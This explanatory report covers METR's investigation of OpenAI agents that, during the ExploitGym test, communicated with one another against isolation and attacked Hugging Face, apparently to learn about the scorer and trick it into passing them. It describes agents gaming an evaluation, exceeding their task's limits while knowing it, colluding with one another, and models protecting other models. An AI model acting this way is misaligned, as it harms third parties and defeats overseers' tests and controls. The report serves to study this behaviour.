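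OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about the program that would score their work, so that they could trick it into passing them. Stealing the answers seemed less important, partly because many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible.

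The agents had worked out how to produce the data they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for obtaining the data in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. The attack depended on this false belief, so it was partly a mistake. The agents had read about the check in the paper describing the test, and METR found no sign that they had formed the belief carelessly.

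METR found strong evidence that the agents recognised their behaviour as unintended, and no case in which one decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One agent wrote that such an attack was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Clearer instructions, which had made Gemini accept shutdown, would probably have helped much less here, because the agents already seemed to know they were exceeding the limits of their task.

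### How sure METR was about the motives

METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them.

These copies examined 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. They could record several motives for each agent, and found an interest in the scorer in 97, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help peers in 21. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

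METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully and warned that they may contain errors. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misrepresented some of the evidence.

The 97 agents are also weaker evidence than 97 independent witnesses, because nearly all were copies of the same model and they were reading one another's messages. An early suggestion that Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer could have spread through the group, so that later agents repeated it as their reason. A chain of thought can also omit what influenced a model. Summerfield and colleagues mention experiments in which a hint changed models' answers, but the models often left it out of their written reasoning.

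The inference rests on what the agents did as well as what they wrote about their motives. Before the attack, most of their joint work had gone into three ways of fooling the scorer, and they abandoned or changed plans when they learned something new. One agent had prepared an experiment that might help the group understand the scorer, but cancelled it after estimating that it had less than a 5 per cent chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling the agent's own task. A goal of passing the test explains this choice better than a habit or a random fault does.

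The agents' concern for one another is harder to interpret. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some took risks that could end their own runs. In a comment on Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators discussed the incident, a reader suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. That would explain much of the cooperation, since agents with similar problems could benefit from pooling what they knew. It explains the sacrifices less well, though some of those agents already thought they had no chance of passing and so had little to lose by helping. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

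An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. They may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. If so, "helping peers" would describe what they did without identifying a separate desire.

Experiments on similar behaviour haven't settled this. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns of protecting others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents or even something like solidarity. Changing whether a model knows about other models can't separate these explanations, because they all predict more protection when the model knows there are others to protect.

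We can explain what the Hugging Face agents did using their false belief about the scorer and their intention to get information about it. We can also say that many knew they were exceeding their task, if knowing means recognising the limit in their reasoning and taking it into account. METR found only rare, weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people rather than from automatic checks, though its searches could have missed stronger signs. A general wish to harm Hugging Face would add nothing to the explanation.

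The faults were mostly in the test and its surroundings, which gave agents impossible tasks and didn't keep them apart. These faults explain why the agents were able to cheat together, but not why they did. METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

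METR's conclusion will be difficult to test on the model most involved, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and restricted access even for its own researchers. But researchers could give a similar model impossible tasks in a properly isolated copy of the test, with a simulated Hugging Face, and truthfully tell half the agents that the scorer checks only the final data. If those agents submitted the data and ignored the simulated site while the others attacked it, that would be strong evidence that the agents attacked in order to pass. If both groups attacked, an interest in the scorer couldn't fully explain why.
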